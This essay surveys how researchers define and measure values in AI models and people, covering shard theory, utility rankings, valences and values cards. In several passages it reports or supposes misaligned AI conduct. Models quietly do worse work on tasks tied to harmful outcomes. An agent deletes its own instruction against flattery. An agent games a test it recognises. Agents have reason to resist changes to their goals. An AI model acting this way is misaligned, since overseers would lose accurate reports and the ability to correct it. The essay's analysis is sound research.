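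Earlier studies found large gaps between the values models state and the values they act on. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), which reviews some of these studies, also notes evidence that a model's values seem consistent or inconsistent depending on how researchers elicit them. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues measured how much the method matters by having 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They then ranked the same values by the actions each model chose in 3,000 dilemmas, and scored how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means they match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

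When the models always had to pick a side, agreement between their stated values and their choices in the dilemmas varied greatly. For LLaMA-3.1-405B-Instruct, it was about 0.2. That rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let the models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions and ignored those answers when ranking the values. But when the models could also give these answers to the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them. A researcher could therefore report that a model mostly acts on its stated values or that it hardly does, depending on which answers were allowed.

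Mahajan and colleagues left out "Depends" because it doesn't put one value above another. Under the broad definition, it might be the most accurate answer for an agent that ranks privacy and truthfulness differently in different situations. But a model might also answer "Depends" because its training rewarded caution. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could ask the model what its answer depends on, change that feature of the dilemma, and see whether its choice changes.

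They also reminded each model of its own stated ranking before it faced the dilemmas. If stated values controlled choices, this should have brought the model's choices closer to its ranking. The match improved slightly for a few models but got worse for many, including those in the Claude family. Similarly, the notice about diabetes on the shop door wouldn't help the woman if she already had her health in mind.

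### Outcomes a model prefers but doesn't work for

Even if a model's stated preferences are coherent, they may not motivate it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the utility experiment with seven models. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, so the preferences were coherent by Mazeika's standard. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. They told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

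Three other models compared the resulting pairs of texts without being told which outcome the writer had been working for. Zhou and Ackerman also tested three other changes to the instructions. The table shows how often, excluding ties, the judges preferred the text written under the first condition in each pair.

| Conditions compared | Wins for the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
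| Plea to make an effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, the models did no better work than with nothing at stake. They could have done better, since a simple plea improved their work. Letting them reason before writing their essays made no difference.

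A decision theorist might still say that a model values the outcomes it ranks highly. Under the broad definition, the ranking isn't a value in translation, because it doesn't affect how the model translates. But whatever produces the ranking does influence answers to questions about outcomes, so a shard theorist could call it a value that is active only when someone asks such questions. This explanation fits the results, but it would have fitted almost any others too, so it is informative only if the theorist can say in advance where else the influence will appear.

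People's work doesn't always reflect their preferences either. A conscientious translator may do her best whichever charity gets the fee. Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. So the preferences may guide some decisions without affecting effort. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost.

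Games give another mixed result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to questions to predict their choices in the last round of each game. No moves follow the last round, so planning ahead can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would get for itself. Errors about the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment varied by game and model.

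By contrast, small details of a situation can have large effects. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports an experiment that resembles the donut shop. Models chose whether to buy a premium product, given a description with a cue to either pleasure or usefulness. Every model chose the premium product more often with the pleasure cue, on average more than twice as often. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one increased premium choices by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account increased them by 36%.

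These cues are clear examples of contextual pulls. A model probably wouldn't mention gift cards if someone asked for its values, and a utility function fitted to choices made without such cues would miss their effect. Anyone predicting what a shopping agent will buy would need to know about them.

The shopping agent also relies on a model's judgements about what its user wants, and these may not be consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that the woman would pay $12 for a salad and $8 for a donut, it should also estimate that a $4 payment would make her indifferent to swapping the salad for the donut. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. An agent that fits one anyway may make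 her preferences look more precise than those answers justify.

### Looking for a pull inside a network

All these studies infer values from behaviour, but researchers have also looked inside networks. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues examined a small network that steered a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese had always been in or near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position, and by changing the activity in those channels they could partly control where the mouse went.

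The experiment gave shard theorists a simple case of two contextual pulls in one agent, and showed that researchers could find and alter part of one of them. It provided no evidence about endorsement, because the network has no attitude to its own pull towards cheese. Turner and others soon applied a similar technique to language models. They recorded how a model's internal activity differed between two words, such as "love" and "hate", and added that difference to the model's activity while it was writing, which changed what it wrote.

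Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple formula could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and that it worked better in larger models. This shows that the information is present, but not that it guides decisions. To show that, they would have to change that activity and see whether the model's choices changed, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. This would be worth testing outside questionnaires, because the fitted utilities had so little effect on the quality of work in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

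### Must a good value win in every context?

If values are a utility function that an agent maximizes, a small error in the function could be disastrous, because a capable agent will search for the plans that score highest, including those that score highly only because of the error. Turner thinks this worry is much weaker if values are influences on decisions. He imagines a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about getting her to judge that he works hard. If he cares about her judgement, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her, so her judgement would have to be correct about every plan he could think of. If he cares about working hard, he has no such reason, even if he sometimes lapses.

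Turner concludes that a good value doesn't have to control behavior in every situation. His example is a man who is kind and considerate except in one vacation home, where he becomes angry and abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself and isn't already there, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the anger. His kindness doesn't need to be stronger than his anger inside the house, as long as it guides his decision about where to go.

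This depends on the man knowing what the house does to him, recognizing it before he arrives, and being free to go elsewhere. He also has to have learned this somehow, perhaps only after his wife had suffered. Suppose an AI agent does 10,000 tasks a day, and one in a thousand sets off a harmful pull. If the agent recognizes and avoids 90% of those tasks in advance, it will still give in to the pull about once a day.

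A chatbot is in a worse position than the man because its users choose the context, and a malicious user can write a prompt that puts it in one where it is likely to misbehave. Huang and colleagues found rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", mostly in about 0.01% of cases, and used them to identify possible jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). These cases are too rare to affect an average, but users can produce them on purpose.

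The kind man's case shows that a good agent can have a bad contextual pull, but it doesn't show that developers can ignore such pulls. A developer could train the agent to recognize dangerous contexts, weaken the pull, or put a barrier outside the agent. The barrier doesn't rely on the agent's foresight and works even when the agent gives in to the pull. To choose among these options, the developer needs to know about the pull, whether or not she calls it a value.

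### Whether contextual pulls merge into general goals

The man who sells his vacation home has made his behaviour more uniform. If reflective agents often do this, a few general goals might eventually replace their contextual pulls. In *ricraz's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complains that shard theory's advocates are so keen to reject the picture of a rational agent maximizing utility that they neglect the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

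His own answer is a process he calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, someone who starts out caring about the welfare of the people around her may conclude that what matters is welfare in general, and become a utilitarian. Many people would endorse the first few steps of this process. But the last step could lead her to neglect her own friends, even though she started out caring about them.

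A 2026 essay that extends shard theory to AI agents in general argues that their goals will usually stay contextual. It proposes replacing the utility function U(s), which scores states of the world, with U(s, c), whose scores can also depend on the context c. Part of the argument is a count of the possible functions. If there are ten states and ten contexts, and a function can rate each state only as good or bad, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, functions that ignore context and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, that may use it. A function picked at random from the larger set would therefore almost certainly depend on context.

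Training, though, changes a network step by step rather than picking a function at random. It may favour simple rules that work in many situations, such as "go to the cheese", which needs no separate entry for every maze. We can use the counting argument to form expectations before training, but it is weak evidence of what training will produce.

The essay's better argument is that training for good performance doesn't require constant goals. An agent can do each of its tasks very well while wanting different things in different tasks, and training doesn't constrain what it will want in situations it never met. Another writer gives the example of chess programs, which consider only legal moves and never try to distract their opponents, yet play far better than any human. This shows that great skill can go with a narrow goal. But a chess program never has to manage a long project, where a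 change in its goals could undo its earlier work.

Ngo's view is stronger for long projects. If an agent can foresee that it will want something else tomorrow, its present goals give it a reason to prevent the change, much as the man's kindness gives him a reason to avoid the house. As with the money pump, the agent has this reason to be consistent only where inconsistency would make it lose something it cares about. This reason also doesn't determine which goal will last, which may depend on the context the agent happens to be in when it first becomes able to change itself.

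Reflection can also lead to different goals from the same starting point. One alignment writer, who tries to reconcile shard theory with the idea of a stable utility function, considers a person who is terrified when he sees a spider. He might interpret the fear as a reflex and try to lose it, or as a value and decide that he dislikes spiders. Similarly, someone raised to keep promises might come to regard them as sacred or as a useful way of making people happy. Even if contextual pulls merge, then, a developer couldn't predict from a complete list of them what they will merge into.

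Evidence from current models doesn't settle the matter. Larger models' answers fit a single utility function better, as Ngo might predict. But if general goals were replacing contextual pulls, stated values should also match choices more closely in more capable models. Mahajan and colleagues tested this with 16 models. They found a moderate positive correlation when models could decline the abstract questions but not the dilemmas, and no clear relationship with the other two combinations. A better test would follow one agent through a long project and see whether its preferences in different contexts became more alike as it learned about its own behaviour.

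### Endorsed values in Claude's constitution

A developer may hope that an agent will reflect on its pulls and keep the right ones. Anthropic expresses such a hope in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic would like Claude to hold its values because it cares about and endorses them, not out of pressure or fear. Since everyone's character comes from somewhere, Anthropic suggests that Claude's choices can be its own even though training shaped them, if its actions and attitudes are a coherent, rational and endorsed expression of who it is.

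This is close to the narrow definition. The constitution also says that training is imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not match its description. Anthropic hopes that Claude can find flaws and quirks in itself without giving up its deeper values. So a tendency to flatter users would be a quirk, not one of Claude's values, if Claude disowned it.

Anthropic also recognizes the difficulty that Watson raised with *Brave New World*, whose citizens are conditioned to endorse what the state wants. Training on the constitution affects whether Claude agrees with it, so Anthropic says it doesn't take Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the document is right. The agreement could still matter, because a model that endorses honesty may notice its own lapses and help correct them, whatever caused it to endorse honesty.

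To find out whether it does, researchers need to test more than its statements. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards this by asking models to evaluate futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to dislike reversals of their strongest preferences more. On Lewis's account of valuing as desiring to desire, this is some evidence that the models value what they prefer. But it comes from the same kind of multiple-choice question, and the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

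The two definitions also suggest different repairs. Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's utilities directly. They trained a small model to answer as a simulated citizens' assembly would, and report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. If the utilities are the model's values, this training changes its values. If Zhou and Ackerman's finding applies to the retrained model, the new utilities may do little to change how well it works for anyone. A developer using this method would have to check the model's behaviour on real tasks as well as its answers.

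### What an auditor would miss

Suppose an auditor uses only the narrow definition. She asks a shopping agent what values it stands by, checks that its answers are consistent, and confirms that it wants to keep those values. The agent says it cares about its users' budgets, and may be sincere, but she would miss that it buys far more premium products when someone describes the purchase as a treat. A shop that discovered this could sell the agent more premium products by putting the word "treat" on every page.

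An auditor could also miss how an agent acts on a value it does endorse. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models produced worse work when the prize would fund something harmful, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. She might approve of an agent that avoids doing harm, but she should want to know if it does so by quietly writing a bad grant proposal instead of declining to write one.

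An auditor who uses only the broad definition would find these influences if she tested enough situations. But she would list the agent's concern for the budget and its weakness for treats as two values of different strengths. From that list she could tell what the agent is likely to buy today, but not what it would do if it could rewrite its own instructions or help train its successor.

Suppose two agents flatter their users equally often. When their developer lets them edit their own instructions, one adds a warning against flattery and the other deletes an existing one. The first resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict and the second his willing addict, but measuring how much they flatter people would not reveal this difference. The auditor could find it by giving each agent the same choice in a test. This is more informative than asking whether the agent approves of flattery, though an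 agent that recognized the test might choose whatever it expected her to like.

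## Proposed names for the units: shards, valences, desires and attentional policies

If an auditor finds that an agent flatters its users and reports that it "values flattery", her readers may conclude that it approves of flattery, which she hasn't tested. Shard theorists face the same problem when they describe a woman's pull toward donuts, so Turner prefers to say that she has a "donut shard" rather than that she values donuts. Other writers prefer "desire", "valence" or "attentional policy". These terms refer to different things, some of which are easier to find and count than others.

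### Shards and subshards

Turner took the word "shard" from the phrase "shard of desire" in an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Turner liked the comparison with crystals, which grow and can look different from one facet to the next. Similarly, a shard has subshards that become active in different contexts.

Suppose the woman has often eaten donuts from the shop on her way home, and from a box that a colleague leaves in the office kitchen on Fridays. One subshard makes her turn towards the shop when she smells it. Another makes her linger near the kitchen. At five o'clock on a Friday the two subshards pull in different directions, although the same kind of reward produced both.

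Pope and Turner think that shards share one world model, so the donut shard has no map of its own showing where the shop is. This makes shards different from subagents, which would each have their own picture of the world and make their own plans. In reply to a reader, one of the two researchers guessed that even the most advanced shards couldn't consult private world models, though he said he knew little about how advanced shards behave.

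Another reader doubted that the world model is shared so completely. People who are upset remember bad events more easily, which suggests that people draw on different information in different moods. On one theory of decision-making, separate memories supply evidence about an option one after another. A memory that juice tastes sweet is then a tiny world model that contains nothing about saying "thank you". If each such memory is a shard, a person has an enormous number of them. These shards still wouldn't be agents, since a single memory can't make a plan.

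The definition doesn't settle the number of shards either. It groups computations by "similar" past reinforcement but doesn't specify how similar the reinforcement must be. Juice and donuts both deliver sugar, so the woman might have two shards or one. Readers of the original essay asked how many neurons a shard contains, whether that number changes, and whether a neuron can pass from one shard to another. One thought the theory needed a more precise, mathematical definition before it could make specific predictions.

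The maze experiment gives a partial answer for one small network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels that tracked the cheese, and they describe the network's goals as redundant and distributed. They could steer the mouse by changing a single activation, but they did not find where in the network the pull towards cheese begins and ends.

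*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes distinguishing the syntactic properties of an agent's goal representations from their semantic ones. In the mouse's case, we know something about the semantics, namely that the channels represent the cheese, but much less about the syntax, meaning how many parts the representation has and how they combine. We would need to know the syntax to count shards.

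### Desires and aversions

Turner is reluctant to take COVID tests, which he traces to having had to isolate after a positive one. Few people would call this reluctance a value, and Turner prefers to call it an "anti-COVID-test subshard". Byrnes replied that he would just call it an aversion. For influences that could pull toward or away from something, he thought "desires and aversions" or "preferences" would do.

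Byrnes is surely right that "aversion" suits a man who feels dread when he sees the test kit. The word is less suitable if the idea of taking a test stops occurring to him, because then he needn't feel anything. "Subshard" covers both cases, but to use it correctly we have to know that past reinforcement caused the change, whereas the man can report his dread without knowing where it came from.

Another reader observed that philosophers would call Pope and Turner's values "desires" and keep "value" for how good something is. He also thought "desire" was a difficult word to use about AI, because it arguably implies consciousness. If a desire is a disposition to act, as one theory holds, the word doesn't imply consciousness, but a developer who writes that her agent "desires" approval may still mislead people.

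Desires are no easier to count than shards. The woman wants something sweet, a donut, and the glazed one in the window, and we can't tell from ordinary speech whether that is one desire or three. For practical purposes, we can often ask what would satisfy her. If she would be just as happy with a pastry, her friend with the shopping list doesn't need to look for donuts.

### A number for each thought

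In Byrnes's model, valence is a number that the brain assigns to a whole thought, such as "I'll go in and buy a donut". If the number is positive, the thought stays in mind and the person is likely to act on it; if it is negative, another thought replaces it. *Valence & Normativity* proposes that the number is roughly a weighted average over the parts of the thought, with weights that depend on what the person is paying attention to.

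Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the taste of a donut has a valence of +4 and breaking her diet has a valence of −5. If the taste gets 70% of the weight, the thought scores 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 1.3, and she goes in. If both get equal weight, it scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and she walks on. Her attention differs between the two cases, but how much she likes the taste and dislikes breaking her diet stays the same.

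Some thoughts don't seem to add up this way. For example, people dislike their enemies but enjoy the thought of defeating them. In June 2026 Byrnes revised his account to apply the additive rule only to the brain's learned guess about a thought's valence. He says inborn drives, including social ones, can override that guess. This makes the rule harder to test, because we could explain any failure as an override. Byrnes accepts that in those cases we would have to study how the particular drive works.

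A concept can have a valence too. If "donut" has a positive valence for the woman, her brain has learned a rule of thumb by which plans look better the more they involve donuts. Byrnes doesn't regard this as a judgement that donuts are good. Valences can also spread from one thought to another. In his example, someone keeps switching between the thought of keeping a New Year's resolution and the thought of a loud, cold gym, and after a while the resolution may feel less motivating and the gym less unpleasant.

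Valences are easy to count in principle, since each thought has one. But the woman has a new thought every few seconds, so a list of valences would describe her walk home rather than her character. A valence by itself also doesn't show whether she approves of her craving. For that we need the valence of her thought of herself having the craving.

### Lewin's distinction between values and valences

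The psychologist Kurt Lewin used the word "valence" long before Byrnes. The encyclopedia article *Field Theory* traces it to a series of papers that Lewin and his students began publishing in 1926. In a 1944 essay, collected in *Field Theory in Social Science*, he asked what type of thing each psychological term refers to. Speed and acceleration, for example, are different types of quantity, so it makes no sense to ask which is greater. Lewin thought psychologists were not yet used to sorting their own terms by type.

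In Lewin's scheme, a force is a tendency to move in some direction. Something has a positive valence for a person when all the forces around it point towards it, and is an aversion when they all point away. A conflict consists of at least two such patterns that overlap. Values differ from valences. Fairness guides what a person does, but she doesn't try to reach it as she might try to reach a shop. Lewin concluded that values probably determine which activities have a positive or negative valence for someone in a given situation. He compared them to power, because one person can have power over another without exerting any pressure at the moment.

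On Lewin's account, the tug outside the shop is a force and the donut has a positive valence. The woman's concern for health is a value, which gives the salad a positive valence and can give the donut a negative one. Lewin and the shard theorists both ask what type of thing a value is, but what Pope and Turner call values mostly correspond to what Lewin calls forces. Distinguishing the types therefore can't by itself tell us which one to call a value. Lewin's account does explain how a value could last while the pulls it produces come and go.

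Its weak point is hunger, which also changes what attracts her. Lewin treats a need such as hunger as yet another type, a tension, but in his short discussion of values he doesn't explain how to tell whether a need or a value has made something attractive. He also uses "valence" differently from Byrnes. In Lewin's usage, activities and goals have valences for a person, whereas Byrnes gives valences only to thoughts and considers the feeling that they belong to things in the world an illusion.

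Lewin's method raises a further difficulty for "shard". He says we can find out whether an attic floor will bear a load by looking up how the builders made it or by testing it now. He prefers the test, because something may have weakened the floor since. He held that behaviour depends on the situation at the time, and on the past only through its effects on that situation. If two people have the same craving today, they should act alike even if past rewards produced one craving and an inborn mechanism produced the other. Yet only the person whose craving came from past rewards has a shard. This difference doesn't matter for predicting what they will buy, but it does matter to a developer who wants to train an agent without the craving.

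### Attentional policies and values cards

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use the term "attentional policies" for the criteria people attend to when they choose. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes. They call a policy "constitutive" if the person considers attending to that criterion part of living well, and they define a value as a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same sort of choice. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) had already proposed a version of this account as a replacement for revealed preference.

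They record each value on a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of policies. A talk about the method, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, advises listeners to ignore the title and summary and look at the list. The list distinguishes values that share a name. Three people might all tick "honesty" in a survey, but they would get different cards if one attends to doubts about her evidence, another looks for wording that nobody will misunderstand, and the third notices whether her words feel true to herself.

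Klingefjord and colleagues produced the cards by having a chatbot based on GPT-4 interview 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and politics. Each participant considered how ChatGPT should answer one of three questions, such as one from a Christian girl who wanted advice about whether to have an abortion. If someone replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made, or about a person they admired, and what they or that person had attended to.

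About 97% of participants arrived at a card, and the whole process took a median of 15 minutes. They then read stories, written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. The result was a map of 85 values with 100 links between them. Each link meant that most of those asked thought one value wiser than another in a certain context. 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair place on the map.

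These figures show that people recognized themselves in the cards, but not that the cards describe what they attend to when they choose. A person may accept a description because it is flattering. Researchers could check what people attend to, for instance by watching where a shopper looks and what she puts back on the shelf. The total of 85 also depends on how specific the cards are, which the researchers say they can adjust. They acknowledge that GPT-4's biases may have influenced the judgements of wisdom, because it wrote the stories.

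This definition depends mostly on the word "constitutive", and it isn't always clear what the word covers. Suppose a man is honest on Monday because he wants to get something off his chest, and on Tuesday because he has come to think honesty worthwhile whatever its consequences. Only Tuesday's honesty is a value under this definition, but he may not know which motive he is acting on. The interviewers' *Check List for Values Cards* is meant to help by excluding whatever people do because of a clear goal or fear, to meet others' expectations, or because they have internalized a norm. This would exclude Huck Finn's belief that he ought to turn Jim in. His attention to Jim's safety wouldn't qualify either, since he doesn't see it as part of living well.

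The donut's pull usually doesn't count as a value under this definition either. The smell captures the woman's attention, but she doesn't think noticing it makes her life better. A man who savours pastries and thinks this is part of living well could have a card about it. So the definition resembles the narrow one, except that the person must approve of a way of paying attention rather than a desire.

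Later work has made the proposal more ambitious without testing it much further. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes attentional policies among its "thick models of value". These are meant to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions, whereas a ranking of preferences mixes them all together. The paper compares the models to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not its content. This comparison understates how much the models limit content, because excluding addictions already takes a side on whether Frankfurt's willing addict values the drug. The paper describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

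A related experiment gives some reason for caution about learning values through conversation. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from casual chats, and participants compared its chart with one from a standard questionnaire without knowing which was which. Seventy-five percent preferred the questionnaire's chart, and the model did poorly on values that had never come up in the chats. But the study used Schwartz's broad values rather than attentional policies, and people in a values-card interview answer direct questions about the choice at issue.

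### The case against new words

One critic of shard theory wrote that almost none of its true claims were original. He complained that its vocabulary made it harder for alignment researchers to find earlier research and for people from other fields to contribute. Other readers' comments support him, because they recognized ideas from earlier work that a search for "shard" would not have found. One recognized "bidding" from research on the lamprey, a parasitic fish. In one account of its brain, a group of structures called the basal ganglia holds back every behaviour by default. Separate regions put in bids for behaviours such as fleeing and feeding. The striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia, selects the strongest bid, and only that behaviour goes ahead. Another reader was reminded of "options" in reinforcement learning, which are partial policies that a higher-level controller can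 switch on and off.

The usual defense of the new terms is that the old ones imply endorsement. This is a good reason to avoid "value", because people who hear that a woman values donuts tend to assume that she approves of wanting them, but it doesn't rule out "desire", since people can have desires they disown. The case for "shard" has to be that, unlike "desire", it implies that past reinforcement formed the pull.

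That makes "donut shard" a risky label for a pull whose history we don't know. Calling the salt-starved rats' attraction to the lever a shard, for example, would imply a mistaken explanation of it. Lewin's attitude to everyday words seems sensible here. He thought they were necessary at the start of an inquiry, but warned that one word may cover several things. "Frustration" was such a word, since experiments showed it leading to aggression in some settings and to friendship in others.

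The table applies each term to the woman's craving, to honesty, and to a fear of spiders that she wants to lose. The fear is a useful test because people may be born predisposed to learn it, so experience may explain only part of it.

| Term | The donut | Honesty | The fear of spiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard | A donut shard, if past rewards formed the craving | One shard or several, depending on which rewards encouraged it | A shard only so far as past reinforcement formed it |
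| Desire or aversion | A desire she disowns | A desire to tell the truth, an aversion to lying, or both | An aversion she disowns |
| Valence, for Byrnes | Positive for the thought of eating it, negative for the thought of craving it | Positive for the thought of being honest, which makes honest plans more attractive | Negative for the thought of a spider and for the thought of being afraid |
| Lewin's types | The donut has a positive valence and the tug is a force | A value, which gives truthful acts a positive valence | Forces away from spiders, often ones she only expects to meet |
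| Attentional policy | Not a value, unless she thinks savouring it is part of living well | At least three different values, each with its own card | Not a value, because she looks out for spiders from fear |
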